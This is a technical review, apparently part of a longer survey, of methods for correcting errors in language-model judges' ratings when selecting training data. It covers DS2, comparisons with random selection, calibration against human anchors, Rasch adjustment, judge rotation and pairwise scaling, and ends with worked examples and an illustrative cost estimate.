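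Next, DS2 estimates a score transition matrix for each rater. For every possible true score, the matrix gives the probability that the rater assigns each score from 0 to 5. Nobody knows the true scores, so DS2 estimates these probabilities by comparing the ratings of similar examples. It converts each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and assumes that an example and its two nearest neighbours have the same true score. Under that assumption, any disagreement between their ratings is the rater's error.

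With only two scores, good and bad, the logic is simple. Suppose half of the examples are good and the rater is wrong 10% of the time in either direction. Two neighbours get the same score if both ratings are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of

$$0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$$

Agreement of 82% implies an error rate of either 10% or 90%, so the method has to assume that the rater is usually right. With six scores and unequal error rates, pairs don't provide enough information, so DS2 uses the pattern of agreement among groups of three.

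The matrix describes the rater's errors overall but doesn't identify the wrong scores. DS2 uses it to estimate how many examples with each score are wrong. If 4% of the pool has a 5, only 3% deserves one, and the rater recognizes 80% of those, then 60% of the 5s are right:

$$\frac{0.80\times0.03}{0.04}=0.60$$

The method would flag the 40% of 5s that agree least with their neighbours' scores and propose replacing them with the most common score among their neighbours. Because 3s are common, this tends to pull high scores down to 3. Pang and colleagues added a confidence setting to limit the effect, but the correction still left fewer high scores and many more 3s.

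Finally, DS2 sorts the examples by corrected score and breaks ties by diversity, preferring examples that are far from their neighbours. It keeps the top 10,000, or about 3.3% of the pool.

### What did the correction add?

Pang and colleagues trained three base models on the selected data and averaged their results on five benchmarks of knowledge, truthfulness, mathematics, reasoning and multilingual question answering. The three middle columns of this table are averages over the three raters, calculated from the published results. "Ratings only" is their version of the AlpaGasus filter, which uses the same raw scores without the diversity rule.

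| Base model | Random 10,000 | Ratings only | Ratings and diversity | Full DS2 | All 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.4 | 58.3 | 60.0 | 60.9 | 57.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.3 | 49.6 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 50.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 35.8 | 35.9 | 36.4 | 37.3 | 38.0 |

On average across the three base models, selecting by ratings alone beat random selection by 0.4 points. The diversity rule added 1.2 points and the score correction added 0.8, so how the developer breaks ties mattered at least as much as correcting the scores. DS2 beat training on the full pool for Llama 3.1 and Mistral but not for Llama 2.

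The gains from correction are small enough that a single benchmark can account for them. With GPT-4o-mini as the rater and Llama 3.1 as the base model, correction raised the average benchmark score from 60.2 to 61.4. Nearly all of this gain came from a mathematics test, where the score rose from 62.0 to 67.5, or 11 more correct answers out of 200.

Repeating the comparison gives better evidence. Pang and colleagues applied the corrected scores to DS2, the AlpaGasus filter and the DEITA method, using every combination of three raters and two base models. The average rose in 15 of the 18 comparisons, fell in two and stayed the same in one, with a mean gain of 0.7 points. The comparisons share ratings and benchmarks, so they aren't independent, but the correction probably helps a little on these benchmarks.

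Correcting the scores made the choice of rater less important. Over five dataset sizes, the gap between the best and worst rater averaged 2.2 points with raw scores and 1.0 with corrected ones. These averages are calculated from the five published gaps and don't match the paper's own averages of 1.60 and 0.70. But at the largest size, 40,000 examples, correction slightly widened the gap.

On open-ended questions judged by GPT-4o-mini, however, the ratings-only filter did better than DS2 when GPT-4o-mini had also rated the training data. Counting ties as half a win, Mistral 7B won 81.7% of comparisons against a model trained on the full pool when trained on the ratings-only filter's selection, and 72.5% when trained on DS2's. The ratings-only filter may have selected better conversational data, or training on its selection may have taught the model GPT-4o-mini's own preferences.

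### Do similar examples have the same true score?

DS2's correction assumes that neighbours have the same true score, but embeddings often place texts together because they share a subject. One published group of neighbours contains a correct sentence using the word "scrumptious" and a failed attempt to shorten a sentence about dinner ("I ate most delicious ever"). GPT-4o-mini gave both a 2. DS2 would treat this agreement as a sign of accuracy, although only the first answer does what the user asked. Other groups fit the assumption much better. Three nearly identical lists of applications of artificial intelligence received a 4, a 3 and a 1, which is hard to explain except as rater error.

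When the assumption fails, the method counts real differences in quality as rating errors. In the two-score example, if the rater were perfect but 10% of neighbouring pairs differed in quality, the scores within a pair would match 90% of the time, and the method would give an estimated error rate of about 5%.

Pang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't test for violations directly without true scores. As indirect evidence, they measured how far each example's score was from its neighbours' scores. With GPT-4o-mini, the average gap was at most one point in 81.0% of groups. Correction raised this share to 82.5%, and Llama's from 58.3% to 78.8%.

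This is weak evidence because the correction moves scores toward those of their neighbours, which should shrink the gaps whether or not neighbouring examples deserve the same score. Small gaps also occur by chance when scores are bunched together. If a rater ignored the examples and randomly gave 70% of them a 3, 15% a 2 and 15% a 4, about 93% of groups would pass the same test.

DS2 also assumes that the rater makes the same kinds of error on every example, and that its errors on neighbours are independent given their true score. These assumptions rule out several errors that matter for selection. If a rater scores everything a point too low, neighbours' scores still agree and the estimated matrix shows no error. The same happens if the rater is too strict only about code, because the neighbours of code examples are mostly other code examples. The correction can therefore help with erratic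 scores but not with severity, whether constant or specific to a topic.

DS2 may favor some topics over others. WizardLM, a set of instructions and answers written by ChatGPT, made up a third of the pool but 60% to 70% of the examples that DS2 selected. WizardLM may simply be the best of the five datasets, but some of DS2's gain over random selection could still come from choosing it more often. A random sample with the same mix of sources would be a fairer comparison.

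In the successor to DS2, Yang and colleagues used the corrected scores differently, to select 123,786 low-scoring examples for rewriting. Most of their improvement came from the rewriting procedure. Detailed rules and repeated checks raised the benchmark average from 45.6 to 52.2 for Mistral 7B and from 51.9 to 57.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with just asking a model to merge examples. These results provide little evidence about whether the correction identified the right examples.

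### Does selection by score beat random selection?

Evidence is mixed on whether selecting data by language-model ratings works better than selecting it at random. *The Harder The Better* (2025) trained models on 2,600 examples from the AlpaGasus selection and on 2,600 random Alpaca examples, and reported a clear advantage for the AlpaGasus ones. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that filtering with DeepSeek-V3 generally beat random filtering when training Llama 2 7B Chat, although random filtering sometimes caught up at intermediate dataset sizes. In the DEITA experiments, selecting examples by quality ratings given one at a time did worse than random selection.

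Larger pools make random selection harder to beat. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared six selection methods with five random draws, selecting 10,000 examples from each of two collections of about a million and more than 440,000 examples. Only one method, SelectIT, relies on ratings like those of a judge model. It asks a model to rate each example from 1 to 5 under several wordings of the prompt, gives higher scores when the model is confident, and lowers them when the ratings vary across wordings.

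| Pool and base model | SelectIT | Five random draws |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Qwen2 7B | 57.99 | 57.04 to 59.26 |
| OpenHermes, Llama 3 8B | 51.79 | 51.64 to 54.01 |
| WildChat, Qwen2 7B | 58.72 | 58.52 to 59.55 |
| WildChat, Llama 3 8B | 51.15 | 52.79 to 54.35 |

SelectIT never beat the best of five random draws, and in one case it did worse than all five. But these raters were small models, with at most 8 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues left out methods such as AlpaGasus and DEITA, which use a stronger outside model, because rating so many examples would have cost too much.

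They also report that no method was significantly better than random selection. That test is weak evidence because it pools results from benchmarks whose typical scores range from about 30 to more than 80. A gain of a few points would be almost impossible to detect among such large differences.

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, used an even larger pool of 5.8 million examples. Two of the scores they tested are similar to ratings by language models in that they are assigned to each example without reference to the tasks the developer cares about. They didn't test ratings by language models themselves. Perplexity, the first score, measures how poorly a model predicts the text. Instruction-following difficulty (IFD), the second, measures how little the instruction helps the model predict the answer.

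When 326,000 examples were selected, models trained on the highest-perplexity examples averaged 36.6 across benchmarks and those trained on the highest-IFD examples averaged 35.7, compared with 44.5 for a plain random sample. Results for the IFD selection varied most between tests. It led to a score of 57.4 on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended conversation, against 33.9 for the random sample, but only 17.0 against 81.5 on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage.

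Selecting 10,000 examples by perplexity or IFD gave worse results from a pool of 5.8 million than from a pool of 200,000. The average fell from 34.2 to 30.4 for perplexity and from 38.7 to 35.8 for IFD, while random selection with equal numbers from each source fell only from 42.2 to 41.1. A good score should work better with the larger pool, which allows stricter selection (a selection intensity of about 3.2, compared with 2.06). The most extreme scores were apparently a poor guide to usefulness. Ratings by a judge model could fail in the same way if examples get top scores for length or polish.

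A selection method can still beat random selection on this scale. RDS+ chooses examples whose internal representations in a model are similar to those of samples from the target tasks. It scored 50.9, compared with 47.5 for balanced random selection, which takes equal numbers from each source. But RDS+ needs suitable samples. On a second pool, it scored 76.1 with samples from the target tasks, compared with 74.7 for balanced random selection. Its score was 67.3 when the samples came from Arena Hard, a separate set of difficult user requests.

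### Coverage, quality and dataset size

One explanation for these results is that top-scoring examples resemble each other, while a random sample covers the whole pool. Ivison and colleagues provide some support for this, since their random baseline rose from 44.5 to 47.5 when they drew equal numbers from each source instead of letting the largest sources dominate. A rater that favours some topics changes the mix in an uncontrolled way, and a change in mix can evidently change scores by several points.

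In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tested the explanation with five measures of difficulty based on a model's training behaviour or predictions, not on ratings. They grouped the training examples into clusters and measured how far each selected subset's distribution over the clusters differed from the full dataset's. Subsets that differed more produced less accurate models, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. But these correlations combine subsets containing from 1% to 75% of the data. Larger subsets resemble the full dataset more and give the model more to learn from, so size must explain part of the relationship.

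Their direct experiment is more informative. It compared random selection with selecting one example from each cluster, without any measure of quality or difficulty, on a varied mixture of 50,000 examples. The scores are averages over three benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning and code, calculated from the published results.

| Share of the data kept | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
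| Random | 46.4 | 48.8 | 47.1 | 49.3 | 49.1 |
| One example per cluster | 46.9 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.4 |

Selecting for coverage was usually a little better than random selection, but not when the subset was 5% of the data. Selecting for difficulty could be much worse than random with very small subsets. At 1%, the highest-perplexity examples gave a score of 11.5 on the reasoning benchmark, compared with 47.4 for a random sample.

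Poor coverage doesn't explain every failure. Xia and colleagues also took the highest-scoring examples within each cluster of the OpenHermes pool. This raised results by 3 to 5 points for one loss-based score but barely changed them for SelectIT (57.99 to 58.02 for Qwen2, and 51.79 to 51.57 for Llama 3). SelectIT's ratings may have predicted usefulness poorly. Variety doesn't always help, either. Guha and colleagues got better reasoning models by taking questions from the best one or two sources than by mixing eight or sixteen. They also found that no method of filtering out bad answers gave a significant improvement.

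The benefit of selecting data also depends on dataset size, but studies disagree about how. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, selected between 500 and 10,000 examples for particular tasks and found that the advantage over random selection shrank as the selection grew. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026), which used records of coding agents at work, found that selection helped more as the dataset grew. Selecting by a quality score based on efficiency and style lowered the model's prediction error by less than 1% at smaller sizes, which could be chance, and by 3.6% with 2,000 records. Doubling the data from 500 to 1,000 records lowered it by about 12.7%. A developer with so few records would gain more by collecting more than by filtering.

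Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the data pools. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) analyses mathematically what happens when an imperfect judge selects examples by difficulty and correctness. In its analysis, a small selected set can do better or worse than the full dataset, depending on the amount and quality of the data.

Comparing a filtered dataset with the full one can't show whether the scores used to filter it are any good. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and search, reports training on three versions of one data pool. The strictest quality filter removed 44.9% of the examples and raised the benchmark average from 67.78 to 68.83. None of the three versions was a random sample of the same size, so the experiment shows that nearly half of the data could be removed without lowering the average, but not that the filter chose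 better examples than random selection would have.

These experiments also leave open whether Rasch-adjusted scores would select better training data. Pang and colleagues had three ratings of every example, and in one test they pooled the examples that the raters had scored 5 and added 2,000 that all three had scored 4. The results (58.2 for Llama 3.1 and 48.9 for Mistral) were below those of DS2 with any single rater, but this method did not adjust for severity. When every rater scores every example, as in this dataset, a Rasch model ranks the examples in the same order as a plain average, so a useful test needs a pool in which different raters scored different examples. In the calculation for a split pool, removing a severity gap of 0.5 raises the average quality of the top 10% only from 1.70 to 1.75, but it reduces the lenient rater's share of the selection from 71% to 50%. Any benefit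 for training would probably come from restoring the mix of examples.

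## Which corrections work, and at what cost?

Each correction for rating errors removes only one kind of error. The work required ranges from collecting a few dozen human scores to making several extra model calls for every example.

| Error | Correction | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| A rater is stricter or more lenient than people | Offset, linear or equipercentile calibration | Human scores on an anchor set |
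| Raters who share the work differ in severity | Rasch adjustment | Examples that several raters have scored |
| Raters disagree about particular examples | Averaging a panel | One call per rater for every example |
| A rater gives many examples the same score | Averaging over score probabilities | Access to the probabilities, or many repeated calls |
| A rater gives many examples the same score | Pairwise comparison | Several comparisons per example |

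### Calibrating one rater against people

An offset calibration adds the same amount to every score, so that the rater's average on the anchor set equals the human average. A linear calibration also stretches or shrinks the scores. In its usual form, linear equating, it matches the human standard deviation as well:

$$s'=\bar h+\frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_s}(s-\bar s)$$

Here $s$ is the rater's score, $\bar s$ and $\bar h$ are the rater's and the human averages, and $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_h$ are the corresponding standard deviations. Equipercentile calibration replaces each score with the human score at the same percentile, so that the rater's whole distribution matches the human one.

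Suppose people and a model score the same 100 anchors from 1 to 5. The people give 10 anchors a 1, 10 a 2, 20 a 3, 40 a 4 and 20 a 5. The model gives 20 a 2, 60 a 3 and 20 a 4.

| Model's score | Offset | Linear | Equipercentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 5 |

With a cutoff of 4, human raters pass 60 of the anchors. The model passes 20 after an offset or linear correction and 80 after an equipercentile one. None of the three corrections can make it pass exactly 60, because the model gave 60 anchors the same score, and after any rescaling they still pass or fail together.

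*LLM Judges as Raters* tested these methods on its Portuguese essays, fitting each correction on 100 anchors and checking it on 400 other essays. The error column shows the average over the 12 models. The last two columns show shares of all essays for Nova Lite with a pass mark of 600.

| Calibration | Typical error (out of 1,000) | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 | 56% | 1% |
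| Offset | 160 | 10% | 16% |
| Linear | 154 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile | 178 | 14% | 14% |

The offset cut Nova Lite's wrong decisions from 57% of essays to 26%, which is still too many to let the model decide alone who passes. The difference between the offset and linear methods could be due to chance.

The audit attributes the poor equipercentile result to overfitting, but the models' modest correlation with the human scores is a simpler explanation. If two sets of scores have the same average, the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and a correlation of $r$, the typical difference between them is $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. The human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points and the models' average correlation with them is 0.515, so the typical difference would be 177 points. More anchors would not reduce it. A regression line, which minimizes squared error, would give $\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$,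 or 154 points. The audit reports the same figure for its linear method, so that method was probably closer to regression than to equating.

Regression has a smaller typical error than matching the distribution because it pulls every score toward the average, but this adds a central tendency. If 10% of examples deserve to pass a cutoff, a rater with this correlation would pass only about 0.6% of all examples after a regression correction. Matching the distribution would keep the pass rate near 10%, so it is the better choice for a cutoff near the top of the scale.

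In a larger comparison, *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) tested 17 methods on five datasets with 5-point scales, including HelpSteer2. An equipercentile method that updates after every anchor ranked first. It cut the median error from about 0.77 points to 0.53 and raised the share of exact matches with human scores from 42% to 55%. The top three methods had median errors between 0.52 and 0.54, so the choice among them matters little. Methods also ranked higher for reproducing the human distribution, which equipercentile calibration does by design.

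No method worked well on BiGGen Bench, where each task has its own rubric, so a mixed pool probably needs a separate correction for each kind of task.

### How many anchors?

In the essay audit, the typical error after an offset correction was 167 points with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. These figures understate the disadvantage of small anchor sets, because an error in the offset moves every example in the same direction relative to the cutoff. The standard error of the offset is about 50 points with 10 anchors and 16 with 100.

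*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no reliable benefit from rescaling with fewer than about 40 anchors. Subasic and colleagues found that a method's error with 100 anchors was typically about 9% above the lowest it reached, and with 200 it was 5% to 6% above. More flexible corrections need more data. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) recommends a linear correction with 100 anchors, but found that with 1,500, a neural network that reshapes the whole distribution did better on every measure.

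Choosing the anchors carefully can reduce the number needed. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) searched for small sets of conversations that calibrated other judges well. For a new judge, matching the mean and standard deviation on eight of these anchors worked about as well as matching them on 32 random ones.

A developer should check any correction on examples that were not used to fit it. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three models scored diagnoses about a point more strictly than expert panels did on a 5-point scale. The researchers used about 300 expert scores to fit a separate non-decreasing curve for each model and each type of score. The average gap then fell to zero, but fitting the curves guarantees that result on the examples used to fit them.

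### Rasch adjustment and a regression alternative

When several raters share the work and their batches overlap, the fair averages from a Rasch model correct for severity without any human scores. The corrected scores are comparable across the raters, but not with human scores unless people are among the raters.

*Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) applied the method to OpenAI's published set of 6,312 human ratings of news summaries. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries from 19 sources from 1 to 7 on four dimensions. The sources included language models, human writers and a rule that copied an article's first three sentences. The Rasch model estimated a severity and a separate set of thresholds for each rater. One rater was unusually strict and also unusually likely to give scores near the middle of the scale.

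T5 ranked highest among the language models by raw averages. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written summaries.

That change is weak evidence that the raw ranking was wrong. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they read, so a rater equally strict with every source would have lowered every source's scores alike. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate model for each source, because they couldn't estimate a single model with a term for source. Separate fits don't automatically share a zero point, so part of the new ranking may come from the method. They call their results a proof of concept.

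The regression model in Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, treats human scores as the target. It assumes that each response has a latent human score $Z_h$, and that the judge's latent score is

$$Z_m=\beta Z_h+\gamma X$$

where $X$ is a feature of the response, such as its length. The researchers first get the judge's probability for every possible score, either directly or from 50 repeated calls, and convert these probabilities into $Z_m$. They then use a small set of human ratings to estimate $\beta$, $\gamma$ and the human thresholds, and solve for $Z_h$.

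| | Many-facet Rasch model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Compares | Several raters with one another | One judge with people |
| Requires | Overlapping ratings | Human scores and the judge's score probabilities |
| Allows for | Severity and, if added, separate thresholds | Thresholds, sensitivity to quality, and features such as length |

The features can change the order of the examples. All six judges in the study gave longer responses lower scores than people did, other things being equal. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is −0.4 per standard deviation of length. If two responses both have a judge score of 1.0, but one is two standard deviations longer, the longer one's corrected score is 1.8.

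With 20 to 320 human ratings, the regression model improved the judges' average accuracy and the accuracy of their predicted probabilities. It achieved most of this gain without using any features. With so few ratings, a developer would do better to leave features out, or to include only one or two that they have good reason to suspect. The correction also reproduces human preferences, whether or not they are justified. If people overrate long answers, the corrected scores for those answers will also be too high.

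### Panels and rotation

Averaging several raters reduces the disagreements that remain after a severity correction, but the gains shrink quickly as raters are added. Kohli's formula gives about 1.7 independent votes for three judges and 2.2 for nine. Giving more accurate judges more weight, or estimating each judge's error rates, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online products, 21 combinations of model and prompt provided about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its members, which Kohli's panel generally didn't.

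A full panel multiplies the number of calls by the number of raters. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, propose rotating the judges instead, so that each answer gets one judge and every judge scores an equal share. Their aim is to estimate an AI system's average score on a benchmark. Suppose there are $n$ questions, $B$ judge calls per question and $K$ judges. Apart from differences between the questions, the variance of the average is

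| Assignment | Variance of the average |
|---|---|
| A random judge for each answer | $(\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}+\sigma^2_{\text{severity}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rest}})/nB$ |
| All $K$ judges for each answer | $(K\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rest}})/nB$ |
| Judges in rotation | $(\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rest}})/nB$ |

Random assignment can give strict judges more than their share of a system's answers. Rotation gives every judge an equal share, so their differences from the panel's average severity cancel out. Having every judge rate each answer also cancels these differences, but the same number of calls then covers fewer answers, so variation between the system's answers adds more error to its score.

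Zhu and colleagues tested judge rotation on MT-Bench, using five models as both systems and judges. Rotation reduced the variance by 27% to 40% compared with random assignment. With five calls per question, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about the best system in 51% of simulated runs. The disagreement rate was 33% with randomly assigned judges, 27% when all five judges rated each answer, and 20% with rotation.

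Rotation costs no more than using one judge, but it doesn't make individual scores fair, so a filter that used the raw scores would still have the split-pool problem described earlier. Researchers can use rotation directly to compare the average quality of several data sources. Rotation also helps with selecting examples because each judge gets an equally good share of a shuffled pool, which makes differences in severity easy to estimate and remove.

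### Breaking ties

If a rater gives thousands of examples the same score, neither calibration nor rotation will separate them. The easiest remedy is the probability-weighted average described earlier. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that this average consistently beat the most likely score, whether the judge rated responses singly, in pairs or in lists. The benefit was smaller when the judge reasoned before scoring, because it then put most of its probability on one score. Taking only the most likely score also discards information, and *TrustJudge* (2025) attributes many conflicts between a judge's scores and its direct comparisons to this loss.

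In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two responses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that rated responses separately gave both the same score in 67% of pairs. For 3,662 tied pairs in which one response was in fact better, direct comparison produced a choice 97.9% of the time and was right 78.5% of the time.

The Bradley-Terry model turns such comparisons into a scale. The log-odds that one response beats another equal the difference between their latent scores:

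$$\log\frac{P(i\text{ beats }j)}{P(j\text{ beats }i)}=\theta_i-\theta_j$$

This model of pairwise comparisons has the same form as the Rasch model, with a rival response in place of the question. A judge's general severity cancels out, as it does when you subtract one of the judge's scores from another.

Pairwise comparisons also have faults. When Züfle and colleagues had models compare pairs of long conversations, two models chose the first conversation around 90% of the time. Their best pairwise judge picked the more successful conversation in 91.0% of easy pairs, compared with 90.3% when the same model scored the conversations separately. A judge can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that such inconsistencies matter less than they seem to, because they mostly involve responses of similar quality, and misordering those does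 little harm to the overall ranking.

Much of the advantage of comparisons may come from where the scores fall on the scale. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), comparisons matched human scores of papers better than separate ratings did, but recalibration removed the advantage. Comparisons also require many model calls. A pool of 100,000 examples contains about 5 billion pairs, and even ten comparisons per example, each run in both orders to cancel position bias, would take a million calls. Comparisons are more practical for choosing among a few responses to one prompt.

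### Putting separate comparisons on one scale

Comparing responses within each prompt can't show whether the best response to one prompt is better than the worst response to another. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, solve this problem for search results. Their judge repeatedly scores groups of ten documents found for the same query, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the differences between those scores into a latent score $\theta$ for each document. The judge then checks every document against five yes-or-no criteria, from "on topic" to "treats the topic in depth". These criteria are the same for every query, so they can link the queries:

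$$\log\frac{P(\text{pass})}{P(\text{fail})}=a_c(\tau_q\theta+\alpha_q-b_c)$$

Here $a_c$ and $b_c$ are the discrimination and difficulty of criterion $c$. For each query $q$, the model estimates a stretch $\tau_q$ and an offset $\alpha_q$, and the document's score on the common scale is $\tau_q\theta+\alpha_q$.

Suppose two queries each have one document at 1 and another at −1 on their own scales, and $\tau_q$ is 1 for both. If the first query's documents pass most of the criteria, its offset might be 2, which puts them at 3 and 1. If the second query's documents fail most of the criteria, its offset might be −1, which puts them at 0 and −2. The first query's weaker document now ranks above the second query's stronger one, but the order within each query hasn't changed.

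Schmidt and colleagues compared the results with blind grades from 46 people. The adjustment raised the correlation across queries between the average score and the average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. For training data, prompts would replace queries and responses would replace documents, but the developer would need criteria that mean the same thing for code as for conversation. The same judge makes the comparisons and applies the criteria, so an error that affects both will remain.

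### What these corrections can't change

A strictly increasing rescaling never changes one rater's ranking. In Subasic and colleagues' tests, the median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 before and after calibration, but calibration brought the small model gpt-oss-20b within 0.023 points of GPT-5's average error. A small calibrated judge may therefore be good enough for applying a score cutoff, but calibration won't improve its top-k list. Only corrections that treat examples differently, such as a separate offset for each subject or rater, can change the order.

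Putting judges on the same scale doesn't make them accurate. Züfle and colleagues fitted their corrections to conversations between people and applied them to calls that people made to AI agents. The corrections cut the average distance between the judges' score distributions from 1.44 to 0.29. But when the judges had to pick the agent that handled a task better, none of them beat the rule of preferring the shorter call, which was right 65% of the time.

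Human anchors contain errors too. The trained raters of the OpenAI summaries agreed only moderately with one another, with weighted kappas between 0.31 and 0.50. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) examined pairs of texts that a language model and the original human annotations ranked in opposite orders. Four new annotators judged the pairs blind and usually agreed with the model. This shows that a gap between model and human scores isn't always due to model error, but it doesn't show that the model was better overall, because the study looked only at disagreements.

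Corrections that don't use human scores, such as DS2 or a Rasch model fitted only to language models' ratings, can't detect an error that all the ratings share.

### An illustration: 100,000 examples and three models

This design is an illustration that nobody has tested as a whole. A developer has 100,000 examples of code, mathematics and conversation, and wants the best 10,000. Three models from different companies will rate them using the same prompt.

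| Step | Examples | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle each subject and deal the examples to the three models in rotation | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Have the other two models rate a random overlap sample, 1,000 from each subject | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| Choose 100 anchors per subject from the overlap and have all three models rate them again | 300 | 900 |
| After correcting for severity, have the other two models rate the top 20,000 | 20,000 | Up to 40,000 |
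| Total | | Up to 146,900 |

Two people also score each anchor, which adds 600 human scores.

The overlap shows how the models differ in severity on each subject. If the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 1 point, the average difference over 1,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.03 points. The second round of calls on the anchors measures how consistent each model is with itself.

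The human scores show whether the three models are collectively too strict on a subject. With 100 anchors and the same standard deviation, the standard error is about 0.1 points, so a gap of 0.5 points on code would be worth correcting, but not a gap of 0.1. The same anchors can also be used to audit a model after its provider updates it.

After the first step, each example has a rating from only one model. The essay audit's variance components suggest that a top 10,000 chosen from these single ratings would contain about 69% of the examples the full panel would choose, even with a perfect severity correction. Having all three models rate the top 20,000 would raise this share to about 91%. These figures assume normally distributed scores without ties, so the developer should use probability-weighted scores where the provider allows it.

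At the audit's average price of about 0.4 cents a call, the design's model calls would cost about $610, compared with about $1,250 if all three models rated everything. With short examples, a developer might reasonably pay the difference and skip the shortlist. The saving matters more when the examples are long, when the models reason before scoring, or when each dimension gets a separate call to reduce halo. At a dollar each, the 600 human scores would cost about as much as the design's model calls.
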